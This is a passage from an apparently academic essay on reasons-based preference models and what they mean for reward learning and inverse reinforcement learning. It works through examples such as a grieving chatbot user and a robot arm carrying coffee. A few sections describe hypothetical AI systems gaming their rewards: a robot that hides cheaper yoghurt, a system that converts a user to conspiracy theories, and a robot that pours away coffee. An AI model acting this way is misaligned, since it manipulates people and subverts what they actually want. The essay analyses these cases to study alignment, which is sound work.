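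### Coffee cups

A mentalist still has to explain what salience is. Schwarz's coffee drinker chose for the taste, but the colour of the cups predicted the same choice.

Observing more choices would help here. If we swapped the cups, someone moved by taste would still take the coffee. Dietrich and List's account can include this test. They require only that a motivating reason *may* affect a preference, but they note that one could require it to make a difference, in which case cup colour would not count as a motivating reason. We can't run the test if the colours never vary, and it can't help us define salience if choices are only evidence of it.

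Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a salient property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. This excludes the colour of the cup, but we then can't use salient properties to explain what a reason is. It also leaves the role of attention unclear. Dietrich and List rely on changes of attention to explain framing effects, but someone can stare at a red cup without its colour being a reason for anything.

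### Umbrellas

Some ordinary reasons don't seem to belong among the salient properties. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, a good answer is that it is raining. Schwarz describes the two alternatives, both in the rain. With the umbrella, your arm is in a slightly awkward position and you stay warm and dry. Without it, your hands are free and you get cold and wet. You prefer the first because you stay warm and dry. Unless you care about rain for its own sake, the rain doesn't make either alternative better.

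A reasons structure could include rain anyway. We could rank {umbrella, rain} above {rain}, and the empty bundle above {umbrella}. This gives the right choices in both kinds of weather, but it describes the agent as having a basic preference for umbrellas in the rain. Such an agent would still want the umbrella even when walking under a covered walkway, unless we added more properties.

Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some describe what ultimately matters to the agent, such as being warm. Others are facts that suggest an option will promote what matters, such as the rain. Dietrich and List model only the first role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes fundamental from derivative reasons. In its example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they are a weaker reason because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Their weights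 therefore can't simply be added, and a common response is that the fundamental reason is how miserable the run would be.

### Weight as a difference in expected value

The economist Itai Sher presents a theory of the second role in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (2018), which models how weighing reasons relates to maximising expected value. The guiding idea is that a reason's weight is the difference that learning it would make to how good an act looks. Schwarz sets out the model and criticises it in *Sher on the weight of reasons*.

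Suppose the outcomes have these values, and the chance of rain is 10%.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |
| Advantage of carrying it | 8 | −2 |

We might first try to measure the weight of rain by how much it raises the expected value of carrying the umbrella. But that value is 8 in any weather, so rain would have no weight. Winning the lottery, on the other hand, would count as a strong reason to carry an umbrella, because carrying one as a lottery winner is better than carrying one otherwise. Sher therefore compares each act with an alternative:

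w(R, A vs B) = EV(A vs B given R) − EV(A vs B),

where EV(A vs B) is the expected advantage of act A over act B. Before we know the weather, the expected advantage of carrying the umbrella is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1, so we should leave it at home. If it is raining, the advantage is 8. The rain therefore has a weight of 8 − (−1) = 9. If winning the lottery makes both acts better by the same amount, it has no weight.

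The formula also determines how reasons combine. Suppose a forecast raises the chance of rain to 60%. The expected advantage rises to 4, so the forecast has a weight of 5. If it then rains, the advantage rises to 8. The forecast and the rain together weigh 9, but their separate weights add up to 14. Sher proves that the weight of two reasons together equals the sum of their separate weights when neither reason changes the other's weight.

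The problem is that the weight of rain depends on how likely we thought it was. If the chance had been 90%, the expected advantage would already have been 7, and the rain would have a weight of only 1. For someone standing in a downpour, the rain would have almost no weight. Sher responds with a "deliberative probability", which seems to require us to set aside what we know while we deliberate. The fact that murder is wrong is a very strong reason against it, so Sher has to say that the deliberative probability that murder is wrong is close to zero. Schwarz objects that this amounts to choosing the probabilities to fit the weights we want.

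For a related formula, Schwarz tentatively suggests comparing the case where R is true with the case where it is false. In the umbrella example, this gives the rain a weight of 8 − (−2) = 10, which no longer depends on the prior probability of rain.

In Sher's model as Schwarz presents it, weights come from values and probabilities, so the model relies mostly on utility. A reason's weight can also depend on the alternative without the model going beyond utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which you can stand by while a child is in a burning building, save the child and suffer severe burns, or keep a promise to meet a friend. For illustration, the entry gives avoiding the burns a weight of 500, saving the child 100 and keeping the promise 25. Avoiding the burns is a reason to stand by instead of saving the child, but not a reason to stand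 by instead of keeping the promise. Utilities of 0 for standing by, 25 for the promise and −400 for the rescue reproduce both comparisons.

### Which differences are real?

The objection that a reasons model only relabels a utility function is largely correct for choices we have already observed. If the weighing relation is complete and transitive, a utility function over the same finite set of bundles can fit those choices equally well. Multi-attribute models already break options down into properties, so they can also extend Iris's preferences to a pear.

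A reasons model mainly adds the claim that attention can change while the weighing relation stays the same. This claim rules out some reversals that refitted weights would allow, and it lets us apply what we learn in one context to another. It also matters if we want to change what someone does. Suppose a host would like Coco to leave the big banana for another guest. If the smell of chocolate makes him think about size, putting the pear under a glass cover might be enough, even if he can still see the pear. If he treats the presence of chocolate as a reason to take a bigger fruit, the cover should make no difference. The utilities that fit his earlier choices are the same in both cases, so the host can't use them to predict whether the cover would work.

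## Can reasons be recovered from choices alone?

The host can test Coco by covering the pear, but a learning system usually has only a record of choices. To infer a reasons structure from that record, the system has to work out which properties were salient and how much weight each one had. Different answers can fit the same record.

### Kind replies and brief ones

In a constructed example, a user whose father has died repeatedly writes to a chatbot about the death. Each time, the chatbot offers two replies, one kind but long and the other brief but not especially kind. The user picks the kind reply 73% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means the kind reply scores one point higher than the brief one. Suppose only kindness and brevity could matter, and their weights add up. Three explanations fit these choices, but they make different predictions about a plain reply, which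 is neither kind nor brief.

| | Only kindness is salient | Both are salient | Only brevity is salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of kindness | 1 | 2 | – |
| Weight of brevity | – | 1 | −1 |
| Picks kind over brief | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Picks brief over plain | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Picks kind over plain | 73% | 88% | 50% |

A million more choices between kind and brief replies would not help, because all three explanations predict the same 73%. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal a change in a model's parameters only if it alters the difference between two scores. Here, adding the same amount to both weights leaves that difference unchanged. We would learn much more from a few dozen choices between brief and plain replies.

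Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. Roughly, for each pair of candidate scoring functions, they divide the pair's disagreement about the recorded comparisons by its disagreement about the answers we want to score. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. In the example it is zero, because the explanations agree about every recorded choice but disagree about plain replies. The lower the connectivity, the weaker the guarantee that the learned scores are accurate.

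Pukdee and colleagues also tested the idea on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and evaluated them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test data and gave 74% to 75% accuracy. A third had the highest connectivity and reached 78%, although its scores were the least spread out. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%. The pattern fits the theory, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and four are too few to isolate the effect of connectivity.

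### Revealed salience

Dietrich and List define when choices are enough to show that a property is salient. Their theory predicts definite choices or ties, so in the example we can treat the reply the user picks more often as the chosen one, and a 50% split as a tie.

Adding a property P to one of two bundles, S and T, or removing it from one, gives a new pair, S′ and T′. P is *revealed motivationally salient* if the agent chooses S when only S and T are feasible, but does not choose S′ when only S′ and T′ are. Both choices must come from contexts with the same context properties. If someone buys moisturiser instead of sunscreen on a cloudy day, we can't conclude that they would ignore UV protection on a sunny one.

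To apply this to the grieving user, we start with two plain replies that the user picks equally often. Then we make one of them brief. If the user now picks either reply more often than the other, we learn that brevity is salient. If the user still picks them equally often, we learn nothing about brevity from this test.

The definition is useful only if the observer has seen the right contexts. Dietrich and List require the set of contexts to be *diverse*. Whenever S and T are feasible in some context, there must be a context that offers only S and T. For any set of option properties removed from both bundles, there must also be a context that offers only what remains. For example, if the observer sees a choice between a kind reply and a brief one, they must also see a choice between a brief reply and a plain one, and a choice between a kind reply and a plain one.

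Dietrich and List acknowledge that diversity is restrictive. For example, if a context has the property of offering only expensive things, we can't remove "expensive" from the options without changing the context. Chatbot replies raise a similar problem, since a reply that explains every step will also be long.

When the set of contexts is diverse, every revealed salient property must be salient in any reasons structure that explains the choices. But a property can be salient without being revealed. For example, the user might think about brevity every time but give it no weight, and no choice would show this. Choices therefore establish a minimum set of salient properties but can't rule out others.

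Dietrich and List prove that if an agent's choices can be explained with option properties alone, a structure in which only the revealed salient properties are salient reproduces all of those choices. Restricting reasons to option properties also rules out the method in their Proposition 3, which replaces varying salience with fixed salience by making context properties salient. Suppose the user prefers brief replies to plain ones when asking about trains, but is indifferent between them when writing about the death. If only option properties can be reasons, brevity must be salient in one context and not in the other. However, the restriction excludes people like Pauline, who cares whether a fruit is the last of its kind.

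### Choosing between explanations

When several reasons structures fit, Dietrich and List suggest three kinds of criteria for choosing one.

- **Difference-making.** Properties should count as salient only if they make an observable difference to choices, and the weighing relation should be derived from choices in a systematic way.
- **Other data.** Verbal reports, or the brain's responses to stimuli related to a property, can help to show what is salient.
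- **Parsimony.** The sets of salient properties should be small and should change little between contexts, and the weighing relation should rank as few bundles as possible.

For the grieving user, difference-making counts against the explanation that treats both properties as salient, because one is enough to explain the recorded choices. But it doesn't settle whether the user likes kindness or dislikes brevity. Parsimony doesn't settle this either, because each of these explanations needs one salient property.

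The parsimony criteria can also conflict. If the user likes brief replies about trains, we can keep the salient set small in the grief context by leaving brevity out, but then the set changes between contexts. Or we can keep both properties salient everywhere, which makes the set stable but larger. Dietrich and List mention this trade-off but give no rule for resolving it. The obvious remedy is to ask the user, although people don't always report their reasons reliably.

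### Predictions about new contexts

Which explanation we adopt matters most when the agent faces something new. Dietrich and List describe three ways to predict what the agent will choose in such cases. Each extends a reasons structure that explains the observed choices to further contexts.

Suppose we have concluded that only kindness is salient when the user writes about the death, and that both properties are salient otherwise. All the messages so far came during the day.

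| Predictor | What the new context must share with observed ones | Example | When it is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | the same bundles of listed properties as in one observed context | another message about the death, with a new kind reply and a new brief one | some reasons structure explains all the agent's choices, old and new |
| Semi-courageous | the same context properties as one observed context, and the same options *as the agent sees them* as one observed context, which may be a different one | a message about the death, with a reply that is both kind and brief and a plain one | the structure we started from can be extended to explain the new choices |
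| Courageous | as above, except that only the context properties that affect salience have to match | the same choice at three in the morning | the structure can be extended, and no further context property affects salience |

The semi-courageous predictor can predict choices that aren't in the record because it ignores differences that the agent ignores. For example, the user has never compared a reply that is both kind and brief with a plain one. But if brevity isn't salient, the user sees one kind reply and one with no relevant properties, as in the original choices, and should pick the kind one. The prediction that William would take the medium apple was of the same type.

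The courageous predictor also has to decide which context properties affect salience. Dietrich and List call a context property *causally relevant* if the salient properties differ between a context that has it and one that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as the available contexts allow. The time of day never varied in the record, so the courageous predictor ignores it. If the user only wants something short at three in the morning, the prediction will be wrong, and we couldn't have foreseen this from the record. Dietrich and List give the similar case of an observer who has never seen a context with luxury goods, and so can't know whether they would change what the agent cares about.

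The fewer choices we have seen, the more easily we can find a reasons structure that fits them, so a good fit to a small record is only weak evidence that the agent will keep choosing in line with that structure. Dietrich and List recommend a large and representative mix of contexts, such as a random sample. A chatbot's logs may be large without being representative, because users choose what to write about and the developer chooses which replies to compare.

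### Counting the unknowns

With n yes-or-no properties, the weighing relation has to rank 2ⁿ bundles, and each kind of context has 2ⁿ possible sets of salient properties. For ten properties, both numbers are 1,024. With five kinds of context, there are then about 10¹⁵ possible salience functions, not counting the different ways the reasons could be weighed.

Additive weights make the ranking much easier to learn. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers comparisons that record how strongly someone prefers one course of behaviour to another. The paper suggests that about p + 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough in principle if the reward is a weighted sum of p known properties. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the reward has this form or which comparisons to choose, so a learner needs many more.

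If reasons interact, the learner also has to see them together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models how people discover their preferences through experience, and shows that trying goods one at a time can never reveal how they combine. Someone who tastes fish and red wine on separate evenings doesn't find out how much they dislike the pairing. Ten properties form 45 pairs, and there are more combinations to consider if three or four properties can interact at once.

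Salience adds another layer. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, put it directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a person picks item i over item j is the logistic function of

Σ w_k (U_ik − U_jk) over the features k in τ(i, j),

where U_ik is the value of feature k for item i, w_k is its weight, and τ(i, j) is the set of features that are salient when the person compares i with j. One of their rules for τ selects the few features on which the two items differ most.

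Bower and Balzano's motivating example is a survey in which people judged which of two American legislative districts was more compact. District A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C only 70% of the time. If each district had a single score, A should have beaten C at least as often as it beat B. They suggest that the irregular outline of one district stands out in some pairs but not in others.

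They prove that unlimited data determine the weights if and only if the differences between items, with the non-salient features set to zero, include as many independent directions as there are features. If kindness and brevity are both salient to the grieving user, the recorded choices supply only one of the two directions needed, (1, −1). Comparing brief with plain would supply the other. But if only kindness is salient, that comparison becomes (0, 0), and we can learn the weight of brevity only from a context where brevity is salient.

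This result assumes that we know τ. If we don't, each candidate for τ can come with its own weights, as the three explanations of the user's choices do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different unknown. Its reward model gives each answer an average reward and a spread. If we double every average and every spread, the predicted choices stay the same, so comparisons alone can't determine them. The paper proves that two additional judgements about each answer are enough to fix both. More flexible models may generally need a new kind of data as well as more of the old kind.

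### Preferences and irrationality

An inverse reinforcement learning result from some years earlier is more pessimistic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Without assumptions about p, the observer therefore can't infer anything about R from behaviour.

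We might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
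- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they in fact do, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

A short program can compute each of these from the behaviour, and any correct pair also contains the behaviour, so the absurd pairs can't be much longer than the correct one. Every pair (p, R) also has an almost equally simple counterpart, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it. So we can't even determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it by preferring simple explanations.

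Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic pair would be much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the results as a whole assume a reasonable programming language. They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply.

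A reasons structure also has two parts, the weights and the salience that determines which considerations affect a choice. But salience can only remove a consideration, not reverse it. Someone who gives kindness a negative weight can't prefer a reply because it is kind, whatever is salient. Dietrich and List also assume that agents choose what ranks highest among the options as they see them, which excludes the twin. The pair that rewards people for whatever they do has a closer counterpart, a reasons structure with properties so specific that it could fit any choices. Dietrich and List exclude those properties. The reasons model therefore avoids the absurd explanations by making normative assumptions of its own.

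It also leaves one of Armstrong and Mindermann's questions open. Bower and Balzano assume that a person's true ranking uses all the features, so they would treat the user's neglect of brevity as a distortion. A designer could just as well take it to reflect what the user wants while grieving, since the same choices fit both views.

### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set irrationality aside and asked what a learner with the right model of behaviour and unlimited data still can't determine. They grouped together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every function in the group serves that purpose equally well. For example, a chatbot that will only ever choose between kind and brief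 replies doesn't need to identify which of the three explanations is correct.

They show that noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones. A user who picks the kind reply every time reveals only that they prefer it, while a user who picks it 73% of the time also reveals how strongly. This works only if the noise has the form that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, which is a strong assumption when the user is grieving.

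Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. Dietrich and List demand diverse contexts for much the same purpose.

The ambiguity becomes serious when the learner applies its reward function somewhere new. Suppose a bus goes to the park or the market with equal probability, and we observe how often someone takes it. Rewards of 5 for each destination fit these choices as well as 9 for the park and 1 for the market, because both pairs average 5. If the bus starts going only to the market, the first pair predicts a reward of 5 for taking it and the second predicts 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of data sources, the learned reward can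 be almost anything wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the state an action leads to, as it does in the bus example.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this analysis with the problem of wrong behavioural models. For three standard models, they derive exactly how a person's behaviour can depart from the model without leading the learner to false conclusions about the reward. They also review earlier evidence that wrong models can cause large errors and that better ones reduce them, which gives a learner some reason to model salience if salience varies. One study they cite found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. A reasons model helps explain this, since an observer who missed the second apple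 in Sen's basket would also miss the guest's politeness.

Learned scores may not reveal that the underlying model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to simulated choices that no single score could explain. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model was correct. Yet the learned scores converged to the same target in both cases.

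### Does a reasons structure help?

Whether a reasons structure makes the problem harder depends on the model it is compared with. With ten properties, five kinds of context and additive weights, the models have the following numbers of unknowns.

| Model | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| One set of weights for all contexts | 10 weights |
| Reasons structure | 10 weights and 50 yes-or-no answers about salience |
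| Separate weights for each context | 50 weights |

A reasons structure is harder to learn than a single weighted sum, but it should be easier to learn than separate weights for each context, because what the learner finds out about a weight in one context also applies in the others.

The example of the grieving user shows how this can help. Suppose that, when asking about trains, the user picks kind replies over plain ones 73% of the time, and brief replies over plain ones just as often. Both properties then have a weight of 1. If both were salient in the grief context, the user would pick kind and brief replies equally often. If only brevity were salient, the user would pick the kind reply over the brief one 27% of the time. The user actually picks the kind reply 73% of the time, which is possible only if kindness is salient and brevity is not. So we can tell what is salient in the grief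 context without offering a plain reply there.

However, this inference assumes that the weights stay the same. If grief doubled the weight of kindness and left brevity at 1, the user would also pick the kind reply 73% of the time. We would then wrongly conclude that brevity had stopped mattering. The psychological evidence doesn't justify that assumption, so a learner should compare brief and plain replies in the grief context as well.

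*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this sort of check more generally. It argues that developers should deliberately vary the hidden factors that might explain people's choices, rather than rely on passively collected comparisons. Changing the reward model's design can help, but only to a limited extent.

Another approach is to ask people about the features themselves. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people see two situations and say in which one a particular feature is better respected, or that there is no difference. The answers show how context changes that feature's importance, separately from its weight against other features. People can also say that a feature doesn't depend on context, so the learner doesn't need to ask about it.

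*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes asking people to describe their priorities in writing first, then using comparisons only to find the weights. Once the priorities are known, each comparison puts a linear constraint on the weights, which makes them much easier to learn. The paper argues that even an approximate list may be better than forcing everyone's preferences into a simple formula. But leaving out a priority can distort the weights of the others. Suppose the grieving user gives kindness a weight of 2 and the other property a weight of 1, but mentions only kindness. The learner would give kindness a weight of 1 and predict that the user picks a kind reply over a plain one 73% of the time, when the true figure is 88%.

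## How could inverse reinforcement learning use a reasons model?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's preferences from whole courses of action, such as the route someone takes across a kitchen. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the reward for each state is a weighted sum of features. We can turn this into a reasons model by letting the context switch each feature on or off.

### A reward with a mask

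In a hypothetical example, Nadia teaches a robot arm to bring her a cup by guiding the arm along the route she wants. The direct route is 2 metres long and passes over her laptop for one second. The detour is 3 metres long and avoids the laptop. Nadia always cares about distance, but she thinks about the laptop only when the cup is full.

We write φ_k(s) for the amount of feature k in state s and w_k for its weight. The *mask* m_k(c) is 1 if feature k is salient in context c, and 0 if it isn't. The reward is then

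R(s, c) = Σ m_k(c) w_k φ_k(s) over all features k.

If the context stays the same along a path ξ, the rewards add up to

R(ξ, c) = Σ m_k(c) w_k Φ_k(ξ),

where Φ_k(ξ) is the total amount of feature k along the path. The probability that Nadia demonstrates this path is

P(ξ | c) = exp R(ξ, c) / Σ exp R(ξ′, c) over all paths ξ′ she could have taken.

With only two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The likelihood of several demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. The learner searches for a mask and weights that make this product large.

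Suppose distance has a weight of −1 per metre and being over the laptop has a weight of −3 per second.

| Cup | Salient features | Direct route | Detour | Chance of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | distance, laptop | −5 | −3 | 88% |
| empty | distance | −2 | −3 | 27% |

The mask is the salience function, and the weights determine the weighing relation. Because the mask depends only on the context, it satisfies Dietrich and List's invariance constraint. The formula is close to the one they derived in 2011 for options with several dimensions, although theirs doesn't require each dimension to contribute linearly to an option's value.

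Without a mask, a weighted sum of distance and laptop time can't reproduce Nadia's behaviour. If we fitted it to equal numbers of full and empty cups, it would predict the detour 57% of the time for both, so a robot that always took the higher-scoring route would take the detour with every cup. Separate weights for full and empty cups would solve this, but only a mask would let us reuse the laptop's weight of −3 for soup, if the laptop is also salient when Nadia carries it.

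As with the grieving user, several explanations fit the same choices. Two features and two contexts allow 16 masks, and six of them fit the percentages in the table perfectly if the weights can be positive or negative. A practical method therefore needs another source of information about salience, such as what people say.

### What additivity costs

The masked reward can't represent interactions between salient features, just as additive weights couldn't represent the preferences of the dinner guest who wanted white wine with fish and red with meat. If Nadia dislikes the arm moving fast only when it is near her, a designer has to anticipate this and add "fast and near" as a separate feature.

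The mask can represent an interaction between properties if one of them belongs to the context. For example, a full cup makes the laptop relevant to the choice of route, though the full cup isn't itself a reason against either route. We can't treat the arm's speed this way, because the robot chooses its speed as it moves.

Additivity also excludes strict priorities when criteria vary by degree. Alice, the house buyer with a checklist, could use weights of 4, 2 and 1 to rank her criteria strictly because each was a yes-or-no property. But a robot's risk of hurting someone can be higher or lower, so however heavily we weight safety, a gain in speed can outweigh a small enough increase in risk.

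Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If a rule ranks all policies by combining several rewards, a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce that ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes strict priorities, apart from some trivial cases. It also generally excludes judging a policy by its worst score, or requiring a minimum score on one aim before pursuing another.

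The result concerns the ranking of all policies. If we only want one particular policy to rank highest, and it always takes the same action in the same state, some reward will achieve that. But Skalse and Abate point out that we often can't find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### Properties that depend on the alternatives

Pauline, the polite dinner guest, takes an apple from the basket only if it isn't the last of its kind. If the state records only that she has taken an apple, it covers both polite and rude choices, and no single reward for it can be right in both cases. The state must also include what was in the basket when she chose.

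Rewarding a relational property creates a problem that doesn't arise in a single choice, because an agent that acts repeatedly can change its own options. Suppose a robot fetches fruit for Pauline and gets a reward whenever the fruit is polite to take. It could put a second apple in the basket and then take the first. Pauline might not mind that, but she surely would mind if a robot rewarded for buying the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf hid the cheaper ones and bought an expensive one. Each robot makes its rewarded property true, and the reward doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of doing so.

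Some relational properties concern what the agent could do next. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. They call such tasks *modal* and prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express them. In a single, fully known environment, we could work out in advance which states allow a return and add that as a feature. But if someone locked a door, the feature would be wrong, even though the instruction hadn't changed.

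### When salience changes along the way

So far the context has stayed the same along each path. It changes for the alcoholic who avoids a bar because he expects the pleasures of wine to become salient inside. Suppose each drink has a weight of 2 for its taste and −3 for its harm. Only the harm is salient to him outside the bar, and only the taste is salient inside. He can go in and have three drinks, or go home.

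| Reasons used to judge the plan | Three drinks | Going home |
|---|---|---|
| those salient at each moment | 6 | 0 |
| those salient at the start | −9 | 0 |
| taste and harm throughout | −3 | 0 |

In the formula, the top row uses m_k(c_t), the mask at each moment t, and the middle row uses m_k(c_0), the mask at the start. The weights are the same in every row, so they can't determine which row to use. A reasons structure describes what he would choose in each context, but not which context should take precedence.

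*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for any reward that changes over time. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and gives it −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one 100 points. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever there are more than two steps. A system that uses only his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

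Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing between a person's preferences at different times. All of them either encourage undesirable influence or are so cautious that in many settings they allow only inaction. Including the person's current preferences in the state doesn't help, because the state would then record which preferences the person has at each moment but not which ones should count.

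A mask gives a planner a particular incentive to influence the context, because anything bad stops counting once it isn't salient. Nadia's robot loses 3 points if it carries a full cup along the detour, but only 2 if it pours the coffee away and takes the direct route. A reward for delivering coffee would prevent this, but more generally the designer has to consider every context the robot could create.

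Changing salience also makes demonstrations harder to interpret. Two people with the same weights and salience function could behave differently outside the bar if only one of them foresees what will happen inside. If the learner assumes that people judge each part of a plan by the reasons that will be salient when they reach it, it will infer from the alcoholic's decision to go home that he doesn't much like wine. The learner therefore needs an assumption about how people plan.

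### Asking which feature decided

An early way to learn people's reasons was to ask for them along with each comparison. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving in the same scene and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible for that preference. The seven features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. Their model assumes that people are more likely to name a feature if it contributes more to the difference in reward between the two ways of driving.

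In simulations with up to 40 queries, asking the extra question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than asking for comparisons alone. Ten people then answered 20 queries of each type. In ten test scenes, they preferred the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of queries, so these results show that the extra question improved learning, but not how many queries it saved. Each query with the extra question also took more effort to answer.

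In a small pilot study, people also chose between routes more reliably when the robot asked about features. The fitted estimates imply that, for two routes half a point apart, people would choose the better one 94% of the time when also asked about features, and 69% of the time when asked only to compare routes. The extra question may not be the cause, because the algorithm also selected pairs that differed in fewer features, which are probably easier to compare.

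The answers don't directly reveal salience. Suppose a driver gives speed a weight of 2 and lane position a weight of 0.5, and two routes differ by 0.1 in speed and 1 in lane position. Speed contributes 0.2 to the difference in value and lane position contributes 0.5, so the driver will probably name lane position, although both features are salient and speed has the larger weight. Basu and colleagues allow for this by using the answers only as evidence about the weights.

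In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to describe the features that mattered to their choice, and treat any unmentioned feature as irrelevant. Suppose someone prefers a mild green mushroom to a spicy brown one and mentions only mildness. The algorithm swaps the colours and adds an artificial comparison in which the mild brown mushroom beats the spicy green one. Peng and colleagues note that they could have treated colour as irrelevant in general, but they chose the more cautious assumption that it was irrelevant for this pair.

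Even the cautious version can distort the weights. If mildness has a weight of 2 and greenness a weight of 1, this person would usually prefer the mild brown mushroom. But the two comparisons together suggest that colour makes no difference. The swap is safe if colour wasn't salient, but not if the person didn't think it worth mentioning.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on mushrooms with six features and flights with eight. The baselines were ordinary comparisons and versions of the method with one part removed. The full method, which also asked people to compare individual features, needed fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, especially when only one of the mushrooms' features mattered. They show the results as learning curves and give no overall figure for the reduction.

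A study with 36 people had similar results, although the participants judged mushrooms by reward functions they were given rather than by their own tastes. Those who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but with 12 people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. None of these tests changed the context between training and testing.

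### Masks from instructions

Language can also help when a demonstration is ambiguous. *QuickLAP* (2025) learns driving preferences from physical corrections and spoken or written comments. Someone who steers away from a traffic cone also changes the car's position in its lane, so the correction alone doesn't show whether the cone or the lane position mattered. In simulations with up to six features, *QuickLAP* recovered the feature weights more accurately than the comparison methods, and a version that used only language did nearly as well.

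In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model to build an explicit mask. Their robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. The language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. A neural network then learns the reward from demonstrations. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises the network if its reward changes.

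This is a soft mask, because the network can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues compared it with a hard mask, which sets the irrelevant numbers to zero, and with a network that received the instruction but no mask. The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the soft mask, and the hard mask needed up to 33% more. When the language model produced the masks, the hard mask did badly, probably because it deleted information that the reward depended on. A designer who implemented m_k(c) literally would face the same risk.

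The researchers tested the network on new arrangements of objects and new preferences. They trained it on 40 simulated preferences, then trained it further on 30 others. On a real robot arm, they tested it on new preferences without further training. They measured how much less true reward the chosen path earned than the best available path. The soft mask reduced this gap by 45% compared with no mask, and by 59% when the masks were correct.

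But the mask depends on the instruction, not on the situation. If Nadia asks the robot to stay away from the laptop, the laptop counts as relevant whether or not the cup is full. The instruction also influences the rest of the network, so no separate set of weights stays the same when the mask changes. Masked IRL therefore learns only part of what a reasons structure represents, namely which parts of the state a request concerns.

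*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by some of the same researchers, presents FLEX, a more recent method that comes closer to the formula. It uses a weighted sum of features and the same likelihood for a demonstrated path. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations and the list of features from people's corrections. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics, and remove a bowl that doesn't matter from the list.

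The paper compares FLEX with a method that only adds features, a method that only removes features from a long list, and a language model that rewrites the list in one step. Scores run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In seven simple navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while the method that only removed features scored between 0.43 and 1.00. A mask is therefore not enough if the features are wrong. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid laptops needs the broader reason, electronics, to avoid phones too.

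The researchers also tested FLEX on five corrections in a row, with different objects on the table each time. It learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well on earlier and later arrangements, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. Twelve people who typed their own corrections thought FLEX understood their intentions better than the methods that only added or only removed features, although the researchers had assigned them the preferences to teach.

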